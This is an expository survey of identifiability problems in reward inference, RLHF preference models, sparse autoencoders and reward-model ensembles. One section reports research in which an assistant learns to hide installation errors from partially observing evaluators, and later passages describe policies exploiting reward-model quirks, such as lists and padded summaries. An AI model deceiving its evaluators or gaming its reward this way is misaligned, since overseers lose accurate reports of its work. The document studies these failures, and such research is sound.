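Economists have long faced this problem, because they infer preferences partly to predict the effects of untried policies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high. The researchers inferred drivers' preferences under the existing taxes, then used those preferences to predict the effects of lower car taxes and a higher fuel tax. They could not have predicted these effects from a summary of past behaviour, because taxes on new cars had varied little.

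*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a single expert's behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward. Researchers therefore add a convention that selects one. Economists often set the reward of one option to zero in every state. This makes the answer unique, but the data can't confirm the convention. If that option's true reward differs between states, the inferred reward will still fit the observed behaviour but may fail under a new policy.

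Observing behaviour in several environments is a better remedy where it is possible. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a formula for every reward that fits one noisy expert:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, T gives the probability of each next state, λ sets how much the expert varies its actions, and the sum runs over next states. The function v can be anything, so one number per state remains undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result beyond finite sets of states and actions.

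A second expert with the same reward but a different environment or discount rate gives a second formula for r, which must equal the first. Rolland and colleagues proved that the two formulas determine the reward up to a constant exactly when a matrix built from the two environments has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In the example above, suppose noisy experts take the risky action 60% of the time when the first state has probability 0.5, and 40% of the time when it has probability 0.1. If the safe action's reward is known to be 0.6, the two unknown rewards a and b satisfy 0.5a + 0.5b = 1 and 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.2, so a = 2 and b = 0.

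Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts can identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. A driver's routes can't reveal how much the driver enjoys sunshine for its own sake, because no route changes the weather. Route planning doesn't require knowing this, but advice on where to live would. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which experts in two environments provide enough information to behave well in a third, even if the reward remains ambiguous. For an engineer who knows where an agent will work, this guarantee is often more useful than identifying the reward.

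### The assumed model of choice

All of these results assume that the researcher knows how rewards turn into choices. When Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, they assumed that people compare the total reward earned within each clip. Knox and colleagues doubt this, and give an example in which one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

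Knox and colleagues propose that people choose between clips according to regret, which measures how far a clip departs from optimal decisions. The regret of each step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where V\* is the best total reward achievable from a state and Q\* is the best total achievable after taking action a there. A clip has zero total regret only if every action in it is optimal. Unlimited choices of this kind are therefore enough to identify the highest-ranked clips, and from them the optimal actions. Knox and colleagues use this to prove that the choices determine a reward with the same optimal behaviour as the true one.

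The total-reward model lacks this guarantee. Choices between clips of equal length don't reveal the constant that Christiano and colleagues set by convention, and Knox and colleagues found in their experiments that this can badly harm performance in tasks that can end early. Skalse and colleagues reached a more favourable result for total rewards because they allowed comparisons between fragments of different lengths, which do reveal the constant. The difference therefore comes from the questions people answer, which a study's designers can choose.

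Knox and colleagues also collected real choices about a simulated delivery task. The regret model predicted these choices better than the total-reward model did, and it produced agents that performed better. This is good evidence against the total-reward model for that task. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when they lack expertise.

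Researchers can also try to influence people to choose the way a preference model assumes they do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to judge clips by total reward or by regret, and their choices came to follow the model they were taught closely. When people applied the training to a new task, it failed for one of the models, perhaps because they were tired. Rewording the question helped only in some cases. They add that most feedback on language models concerns single answers, for which the competing preference models largely agree. The choice between preference models will matter more for feedback on long tasks with many steps.

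### When people may be irrational

Both models of choice assume that people tend to choose what they consider better. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what can be inferred from behaviour without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which covers everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour π = p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

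Suppose someone orders tea every day and never coffee. They could be rational and like tea, dislike tea but always choose what they like least, or have no preference and order tea out of habit. The same three explanations fit any behaviour. The person could be a rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else, a perfectly anti-rational planner with the negative of that reward, or an indifferent planner with a reward of zero.

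Observing more environments can't distinguish a rational agent with reward R from an anti-rational agent with reward −R, because the two act the same in all of them. Rolland and colleagues could use varied environments only because they assumed that every expert acted nearly optimally. The Bradley–Terry model has the same symmetry. If the probability of a choice is σ(β(r₁ − r₂)), where β measures how reliably people pick the better answer, then changing the signs of both β and r changes no prediction. Developers avoid this ambiguity by assuming that β is positive.

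Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Running any pair that fits produces the behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three odd explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour and a short instruction, such as "choose the highest reward", so they are among the simplest available. And for any sensible pair (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) is almost as simple, because it adds only two changes of sign.

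Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the odd ones, since it has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, one experiment on anchoring found that irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to include why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal and they call it a conjecture, but the result about −R doesn't depend on it. Both the conjecture and the result depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation has the shortest program.

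The result rules out learning values from behaviour and simplicity alone, but even a modest assumption about people helps a lot. For example, assuming that they aren't systematically anti-rational eliminates −R. Earlier researchers had assumed particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred their strength together with people's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People regularly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions that a program could also use.

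The assumptions that remain are harder to settle. Suppose raters prefer the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. They might value length or mistake it for thoroughness. Both explanations fit this preference, and a developer who picks the wrong one will either train a model to pad its answers or remove detail that people wanted.

This wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to predict the raters' choices. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares the case to two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, but a system acting on a person's behalf will do very different things depending on which account of the person's preferences it adopts.

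### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People can be perfectly rational and still reward the wrong thing if they don't know what the AI system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, imagine an assistant that must install two pieces of software. The first installation works and the second fails. In one run the log shows the failure, and the evaluator gives +1 for the success and −5 for the error, a total of −4. In the other, the assistant suppresses error messages, so the evaluator sees only the success and gives +1. Training on these judgments teaches the assistant to hide errors.

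Ordinary training generally makes a system maximise how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues proved that when the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best, it must have at least one of two faults. The system may make evaluators overestimate its results more than the best behaviour would, or it may sacrifice real value to stop them from underestimating its results, for example by producing long logs that nobody wants. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

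This first problem is misspecification, since the standard method assumes that evaluators see everything. Suppose instead that the developers know exactly what an evaluator believes after seeing each log. Lang and colleagues proved that the feedback then determines the value of every sequence of events, except for an added constant and any change that averages to zero under all of the evaluator's beliefs. For example, if a log leaves the evaluator thinking two sequences are equally likely, values of 4 and 4 fit the feedback as well as 8 and 0. The arithmetic is the same as for redistribution, with the evaluator's beliefs in place of the real probabilities. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which behaviour is best even if the environment stays the same.

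Knowing the evaluator's beliefs removes the ambiguity in the example with long logs, but not in the example with hidden errors. There, successful installations look the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the feedback can't rule out a reward that favours suppression. Lang and colleagues tried four versions of these examples with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it three times, though the researchers attribute one of these to luck. They also proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, as long as no ambiguity remains.

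Because no one can realistically know a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of a few features. In one example, an evaluator judges four pieces of code on validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security flaws. One piece has a security flaw, which the evaluator misses. The feedback then contains no information about security flaws, so it is consistent with a reward that favours them. Adding a fifth piece with a security flaw that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first flaw. But this works only if the developers know which flaw the evaluator missed, in which case they may already understand the code better than the evaluator does.

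Lang and Forré therefore allow the developers' model of the evaluator to differ from the true one, provided it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, and they cite sparse autoencoders as evidence that simple translations from those representations to human concepts may exist. They have not yet tested this proposal, which needs a working translation but not a unique one.

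## Proofs about features and directions inside networks

Researchers can record a network's activations exactly and in any quantity, which no one can do with human preferences. But several accounts of what the activations represent can fit the recordings equally well. Mathematicians first met a simpler form of this problem when they tried to recover hidden causes from the data those causes produce.

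### Why hidden causes can be ambiguous

Suppose two independent hidden causes, u₁ and u₂, produce some data, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the pair by 45° gives two other quantities:

v₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and v₂ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2.

The joint probability density of u₁ and u₂ is proportional to exp(−(u₁² + u₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change that distance, so v₁ and v₂ are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Any process that turns the u's into data can be rewritten as one that rotates the v's back into the u's and then applies the original process. The two descriptions give every possible dataset the same probability, but they can assign different values to the causes in individual cases. For example, a case with two moderately active causes in the first description,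 (1, 1), has one strongly active cause and one absent cause in the second, (1.41, 0).

Other distributions can remove this ambiguity. If each cause is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the pairs fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° turns it into a diamond, and the new coordinates are no longer independent, because one can be near its maximum only when the other is near zero. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. In their history of the subject, Nelson and colleagues quote Comon's 1994 theorem that ICA can recover independent causes from a linear mixture, up to their order, sign and scale, if at most one cause is Gaussian.

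The remedy fails if the mixture can be nonlinear, because stretching and squeezing the scale of any continuous cause can make it Gaussian. We can do this to each of two causes, rotate the pair, and reverse the stretching. For causes spread evenly between 0 and 1, this turns (0.84, 0.84) into (1, 1), then (1.41, 0), and finally (0.92, 0.50). The new causes are again independent and evenly spread, and a flexible network can undo the conversion when it maps them to the data. Hyvärinen and Pajunen established this kind of non-uniqueness for nonlinear mixtures in 1999. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that, because of it, no method can separate hidden factors without labels unless researchers make assumptions about the model or the data.

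The activations of a language model are less free than these causes, because they also have to produce particular output probabilities.

### What the outputs determine about the last layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Most models do this by comparing the last layer's activation f(x), for a text x, with a fixed vector g(y) for each token y:

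p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

The dot multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that if two models of this form always give the same probabilities, one invertible matrix A relates all their last-layer activations: f′(x) = A f(x). This map can rotate, stretch and shear the activation space but not bend it.

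The proof is short. For any two tokens a and b, the sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

The left side is the same for both models, so each pair of tokens gives one linear equation that connects f(x) with f′(x). If activations have M coordinates, M pairs are enough to solve for A, provided none of the difference vectors g(a) − g(b) is a linear combination of the others. This is the diversity condition, and it requires at least M + 1 tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 coordinates and about 50,000 tokens, far more than the 769 required.

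Two models that behave identically can have different angles between the directions for the same two concepts. Suppose the linear map A from the first model's representations to the second's turns (a, b) into (a + b, b). Two concepts with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model are at right angles. In the second model, their directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are only 45° apart. The angle is a real property of each network, but the network's behavior doesn't determine it. A researcher who interprets a small angle as a sign that a model treats two concepts as related therefore needs further argument.

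Methods that remove a direction also depend on angles. Arditi and colleagues removed their refusal direction by deleting each activation's component along it and leaving the perpendicular part unchanged. Suppose we do this at the last layer of the two models, where the direction is (1, 0) in both. An activation of (1, 2) in the first model becomes (0, 2). The matching activation in the second model, (3, 2), also becomes (0, 2), but this corresponds to (−2, 2) in the first model. Two models that gave the same outputs before the removal can therefore give different outputs after it.

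Any linear map preserves some properties. A linear probe can be adjusted to give the same reading in both models, and parallel directions remain parallel. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) explains what parallel directions mean for the outputs. Researchers often find that the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is nearly parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". The two differences are exactly parallel, within the part of the space that affects the outputs, if and only if the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is the same multiple of the log ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context. If one model meets this condition, so does every model with the same outputs.

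Marconato and colleagues dropped the diversity condition and proved that two models have the same outputs exactly when a linear map relates the parts of their activations and token vectors that affect those outputs. This holds even if one model has more coordinates than the other. The result is limited to those parts because, without the diversity condition, some parts of the activations may not affect the outputs. For example, activations might have three coordinates while the differences between token vectors all lie in a plane. The coordinate at right angles to that plane then has no effect on the probabilities, so two models with the same outputs can have unrelated values there.

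They then ask when a linear probe that works on one model must have a counterpart in every model with the same outputs. Their example is the question "Is the text written in English?" A model has the property they study if a linear probe on its activation for a text predicts how likely it would be to answer "yes" or "no" if the question followed the text. If the relevant directions lie in the part of the space that affects outputs, either all models with the same outputs have this property or none do. This should reassure researchers who worry that a probe depends on an accident of one training run. But the probe reproduces what the model would answer, so the theorem gives no way to find knowledge missing from the model's answers.

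### Models that almost agree

These theorems are about models with identical outputs. We would usually expect two models to have identical outputs if both fit the data perfectly, but Marconato and colleagues point out that language models can't fit it perfectly. The formula above gives every token a probability above zero, but some sequences never occur in real text. A fixed number of coordinates also limits which probabilities a model can represent.

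In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that nearly identical outputs do not guarantee nearly matching activations, at least when closeness between outputs is measured in the usual way, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes, weighted by p, where p and q are the two models' probabilities for each outcome.

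Suppose one image classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.9998 for dog, 0.00019 for cat and 0.00001 for truck, and another swaps the last two numbers. The KL divergence is only about 0.0005, because the probabilities differ only for classes that are very unlikely under both models. But the proof for the last layer uses log ratios, and the log ratio of cat to truck changes from 2.9 to −2.9, so the activations have to differ enough to produce that change.

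Nielsen and colleagues use this to construct pairs of models. In both models, the activations for each label lie close to that label's vector, but the two models arrange the labels in a different order around the space. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more confident without changing the activations. In one series, the KL divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear correlation between their activations stayed at about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

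Something similar happened when they trained image classifiers with two-coordinate activations. In one run, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses, although their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't imply matching activations. It isn't a direct example of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two models was above 1, which is not small. Real classifiers also use far more than two coordinates.

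Nielsen and colleagues also found a distance between models that, when small, does guarantee similar activations. It compares log-probabilities directly, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones. If this distance is ε and the activations have M coordinates, then the two models' activations differ by at most 2Mε after a suitable linear map, on a scale where 1 means unrelated. The guarantee is weak for large models. With 768 coordinates, it is uninformative unless ε is below 0.00065, and even the classifiers with two coordinates were too far apart for it to apply. They also found that wider networks trained on artificial data tended to learn closer distributions and more similar activations.

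### Earlier layers and the remaining rotation

Safety researchers usually take directions from a network's middle layers, whose activations pass through later nonlinear layers before affecting the output. Nelson and colleagues extend identifiability to such middle layers by assuming that the rest of the network is smooth, maps different activations to different outputs, and nearly preserves small distances, stretching or shrinking them by a factor of at most 1 + L.

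Under these assumptions, one can take an activation in the first model, follow it to the output, and trace that output back to an activation in the second model. This route changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A map that nearly preserves all distances must be close to a rigid motion, which consists of rotations, reflections and shifts. If the activations fill a region without gaps or dents, and if the outputs of the two models are identical, then the activations match after a rigid motion, with an error of at most

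ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ.

Here Δ is the greatest distance between any two activations, and c depends only on the number of coordinates. When L = 0, the match is exact.

With three coordinates, c is about 18.8. If later layers change distances by up to 1%, the permitted error is 18.8 × √0.0201, or about 2.7 times the greatest distance between activations, so the bound rules out nothing. To reduce the permitted error to a tenth of that distance, later layers would have to change distances by less than about 0.0014%. Adding coordinates doesn't make c smaller. The theorem identifies a property that makes activations more repeatable, but its bound is much too loose to guarantee repeatable activations in a real language model.

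The theorem's application to language models is also incomplete, because the theorem requires identical outputs. Nelson and colleagues treat the last layer as the output, but that layer is identifiable only up to a linear map. If the map stretches one direction tenfold, the argument about distances fails. Using log-probabilities as the output could repair this, but then the final comparison with token vectors would also have to preserve distances. The assumption that no information is lost between the layer and the output is doubtful too, since much of what a model computes about a text may not affect its next token.

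Measurements give better support than the bound does. Nelson and colleagues compared two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The average mismatch was 13% of the greatest distance after the best linear map, 15% after the best rotation, and 22% when they only reordered coordinates and flipped signs. A rotation therefore accounts for a substantial part of the difference between the runs.

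To remove the rotation without comparing the runs, they apply ICA to each run separately. They first whiten the activations, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance. This reduces any linear map between runs to a rotation, and ICA then chooses the rotation. They prove that if the original activations match up to a linear map with an error of ε, the processed ones match up to order and sign with an error of at most Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ are constants. The proof assumes that ICA has a clear best answer in each run, which it lacks if the activations look Gaussian in several directions. On the Pythia runs, ICA reduced the mismatch from 22% to 20%, a quarter of the reduction that the best rotation achieved.

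Another theorem gives conditions under which ICA finds the true causes of the data. The causes must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must nearly preserve distances, and the network must reconstruct the data perfectly. For example, when a white square slides across a black image, each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so distances between images reflect distances moved. On four image datasets with known factors, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA scored 0.65 for keeping the factors separate, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods.

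Independence is much less plausible for the concepts that interest safety researchers. Harmful requests are more likely to mention weapons and to be refused, so a method that looks for independent coordinates may combine or split these concepts.

### Two sparse codes for one activation

Sparse autoencoders replace independence with the assumption that each activation combines only a few directions. If this assumption makes the decomposition unique, it can also resolve the ambiguity that remains when activations are known only up to a linear map. A linear map A changes an activation x = Dz, with dictionary D and code z, into Ax = (AD)z. The dictionary entries change direction, and possibly length, but the same entries remain active.

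The easiest case to analyse is one where the dictionary is already known and only the code is in question. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, state the classical condition for uniqueness. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest set of entries that can cancel one another out:

spark(D) = min{‖z‖₀ : Dz = 0, z ≠ 0},

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights in z. If spark(D) > 2m, no activation has two different codes with m or fewer non-zero weights. To see why, suppose that z and z′ are two such codes for the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2m non-zero weights. That is fewer than the spark, so z − z′ must be zero.

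A dictionary of four directions in a plane fails this condition:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.8, 0.6), d₄ = (0.6, 0.8).

The point (7, 7) equals both 7d₁ + 7d₂ and 5d₃ + 5d₄. Both codes are exact and use two entries, so a researcher who had named the four entries could report either of two entirely different pairs of concepts. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3, but guaranteeing that a code with two entries is unique requires a spark above 4. A method that penalises the sum of the weights would choose the second code, because its weights sum to 10 rather than 14.

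The spark condition deals only with exact reconstructions, and real autoencoders make errors. A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, requires every sparse code to have roughly the same length as the activation it produces:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. Suppose this holds with δ below 1 for every z with up to 2k non-zero weights. Then two codes with k non-zero weights, whose reconstructions are a distance e apart, differ by at most e/√(1 − δ). With δ = 0.75, for example, codes differ by at most twice the distance between their reconstructions.

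Checking either condition in full is impractical because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 entries from a dictionary of 4,096. Learning the dictionary as well as the codes requires further assumptions about the data. For instance, if two entries were always active together in the same proportion, no amount of data could separate them.

Even when the answer is unique, training may not find it. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. Such dictionaries almost always satisfy the spark condition. Yet the entries of ordinary sparse autoencoders, when matched to the true directions, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

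### An autoencoder designed to be identifiable

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. There is a dictionary for which every continuous encoder, the part of the autoencoder that turns activations into codes, has an alternative that reconstructs activations just as accurately and obeys the same limit on active entries, but uses different entries for some activations. Two runs could therefore learn identical dictionaries and still differ in which concepts they detect in the same activation.

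Their proof extends the example in the plane to more dimensions. For codes with k active entries, it uses a dictionary that lies within a k-dimensional space. A trained dictionary with 40 active entries per code normally spans far more than 40 dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that a stable dictionary is not enough, but not how often the codes from real autoencoders disagree.

They also proved a positive result using a weaker form of restricted isometry, in which the inequality has to hold only for the combined active entries of any two codes that occur. In the plane, combining d₁ and d₂ with d₃ and d₄ violates the inequality, because 7d₁ + 7d₂ − 5d₃ − 5d₄ is zero with nonzero weights. The weaker condition is much easier to measure because it ignores the vast number of combinations that never appear.

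The theorem applies to two autoencoders that satisfy the condition and reconstruct every activation accurately. It also requires that the observed combinations of entries are varied enough to isolate each entry, and that the weights within each combination vary in every direction. Under these assumptions, the two dictionaries and their codes nearly match, apart from order and sign, and the mismatch disappears as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The researchers put the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In doing so, they found that their original assumption about varied weights was too weak, so they replaced it and repaired the proof. Lean has checked the main argument, but not the step that derives its conditions from the probability distribution of the data.

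With 40 active entries and activations of length 1, the theorem requires every reconstruction to be within about 0.007 of the activation, even if everything else is ideal. The autoencoders in the paper's language model experiments were far less accurate, with mean squared errors of about 0.15 to 0.18, or typical distances of about 0.4. The theorem therefore suggests how to make autoencoders more stable but doesn't guarantee that these autoencoders are stable.

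Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello made three changes to the standard TopK design, which keeps the k largest positive weights and sets the rest to zero:

- AbsTopK, a design from earlier work, keeps the k weights that are largest in absolute value, so one entry can represent both a direction and its opposite.
- The identifiable sparse autoencoder (iSAE) adds a training penalty for violating the approximate isometry condition.
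- A further version, iSAE-ME, computes each code in five steps instead of one, so the encoder can adjust a weight to take account of other active entries.

On artificial data generated from a known random dictionary, the full set of changes raised the average similarity between matched entries across runs from 0.61 with TopK to 0.999 and cut mean squared error from 0.447 to 0.001. The researchers then trained each design several times on activations from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model. In the table, overlap is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either, and code difference is relative to the average length of a code.

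| Model studied | Design | Mean squared error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active entries | Code difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 |
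| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.372 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.451 |

With 40 active entries per code, an overlap of 0.398 corresponds to about 23 shared entries, and 0.631 to about 31. On both models, iSAE was more stable than TopK but reconstructed activations less accurately. iSAE-ME was more accurate than TopK, but its dictionaries agreed less between runs and its codes shared fewer active entries.

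The results also give mixed support to the theory behind the isometry penalty. On Pythia, AbsTopK was the most stable design by all three measures, and adding the penalty reduced the overlap from 0.631 to 0.526. On DINOv2, the penalty increased the overlap. When the researchers replaced the trained encoders with a standard sparse-coding algorithm that computed codes from each dictionary, the penalty raised the overlap on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472. So the penalty seems to produce dictionaries with better-determined codes, but it doesn't reliably increase the overlap when the trained encoders compute those codes.

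iSAE-ME has the lowest error on Pythia but its codes are unstable, so the researchers suspect that different training runs settle on different solutions. They also say the autoencoders may be too small to represent the activations well. With errors this large, the activations may also have many comparably good sparse descriptions.

Greater stability didn't make the features noticeably more useful. In a test of how well a few features could predict known concepts in text, all four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909, with TopK slightly ahead.

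## Refitting reward models and sparse autoencoders to the same data

The uniqueness theorems assume unlimited data and, in most cases, perfect fitting, neither of which real projects have. To test how repeatable a method is in practice, researchers fit the same kind of model to the same data several times, changing only the random seed, and compare the results.

Researchers comparing models refitted to the same data first discount differences that don't matter, such as a constant added to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt or a different order of entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Any remaining disagreement may reflect real ambiguity, scarce data or poor training. Agreement shows only statistical identifiability, because runs that share their data, architecture and training procedure can also share their mistakes.

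### Reward models with the same accuracy

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward models with several seeds, but reported only their accuracy. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared reward models with one another. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same judgments, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the tasks used human choices between Reddit post summaries or between replies from a helpful assistant. A third used labels on individual news summaries to score whether they were faithful to the article.

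Choices between answers determine the scores for each prompt only up to a constant, so the researchers added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Without this penalty, one model might score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than another model does, and the median or minimum of their scores would be meaningless.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons like those in the training data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 percentage points) and 69.2% on assistant replies (standard deviation 0.6 percentage points).

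The models disagreed much more when the researchers used them to choose answers. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models still agreed much more often than chance. Picking different answers also does no harm if they are equally good.

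More worryingly, each reward model scored the answers it picked higher than the other models did. Some gap is expected, because the highest of 16 imperfect scores is likely to be an overestimate. But the gap was larger between models with different pretraining than between models that shared it. Models built on the same pretrained copy therefore seem to share errors, so a developer who varied only the fine-tuning seed would underestimate the problem. Changing the pretraining seed also changed the sample of pretraining text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

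Using the scores to train a language model widened the disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post at intervals during training and measured how similarly the reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training continued, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. The language model was adapting to the peculiarities of the one reward model used to train it. In some runs, the language model's score from a larger reward model eventually fell while the training objective kept improving.

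Preference data contain few answers like those this training produces, so they do little to determine the scores of such answers. Strictly, this is estimation error, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, and unlimited comparisons of its answers would eventually cover them all. But the assistant models learned from about 22,000 comparisons, and at that scale a score that only unlimited data would determine is as uncertain as one that no amount of data would determine.

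One remedy is to average several reward models. In a Reddit summarisation task, answers picked by a single large reward model beat those of the starting language model 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, which might share the errors of the smaller ones, so a second comparison used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data. The averages did better there too, but this comparison revealed more cases in which further training made answers worse.

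Averaging reward models can't remove an error they all share. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies in the preference data were lists, but about half of the replies generated after training on the averaged reward were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The models trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers. The individual reward models rewarded much the same features, so their agreement didn't reveal these errors.

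### A range of plausible rewards

Training 25 reward models is expensive. A Bayesian method instead starts with a range of possible rewards and calculates how plausible each one is in light of the data. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use this approach to infer the reward on which a language model was trained. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from a baseline model, and treat the trained model's answer as the preferred one. The reward of an answer o is

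R(o) = θ₁φ₁(o) + θ₂φ₂(o) + …,

where the φ's are numbers that a fixed network computes from the answer and the θ's are unknown weights. Each weight starts with a bell curve centred on zero. The Bradley–Terry model then determines how much each pair of answers should narrow the distribution.

Bou and colleagues use the spread of this distribution to measure non-identifiability. They add the data in rounds and track the log determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, which falls as the region of plausible weights shrinks. If the region grows, the new data may conflict with the old, or the form of the reward may be wrong.

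In the main experiment the researchers knew the true reward, because they had trained the model to avoid text that a classifier rated as toxic. They report that the region shrank from round to round. Training the original model on the average inferred reward then reduced toxicity about as much as training on the classifier did. This is good evidence that the inferred reward is useful, but several different rewards might have passed the same test.

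The set-up also favours the method. Pukdee and colleagues showed that pairs of this kind reveal how their two sources differ, whether or not the difference has anything to do with quality. Here the difference does reflect the reward. If reinforcement learning starts from the baseline model and reaches its optimum with a penalty of strength β for moving away from it, then

log [π_trained(o | p) / π_baseline(o | p)] = R(o)/β + c(p),

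where p is the prompt, the π's are the probabilities that the two models give the answer, and c(p) is the same for all answers to that prompt. A commercial model goes through many stages of training, so the inferred reward would combine the effects of all of them.

The region of plausible weights can shrink while the ambiguity remains. Suppose φ₁ measures politeness and φ₂ measures length, and in every pair of answers the difference in φ₁ equals the difference in φ₂. The data then determine the sum θ₁ + θ₂ but not how it divides between the two weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data measure the sum with a variance of 1/99, each weight still has a variance of about 0.5, and more data of this kind can't reduce it below 0.5. The region still becomes much smaller, because the sum is now known precisely.

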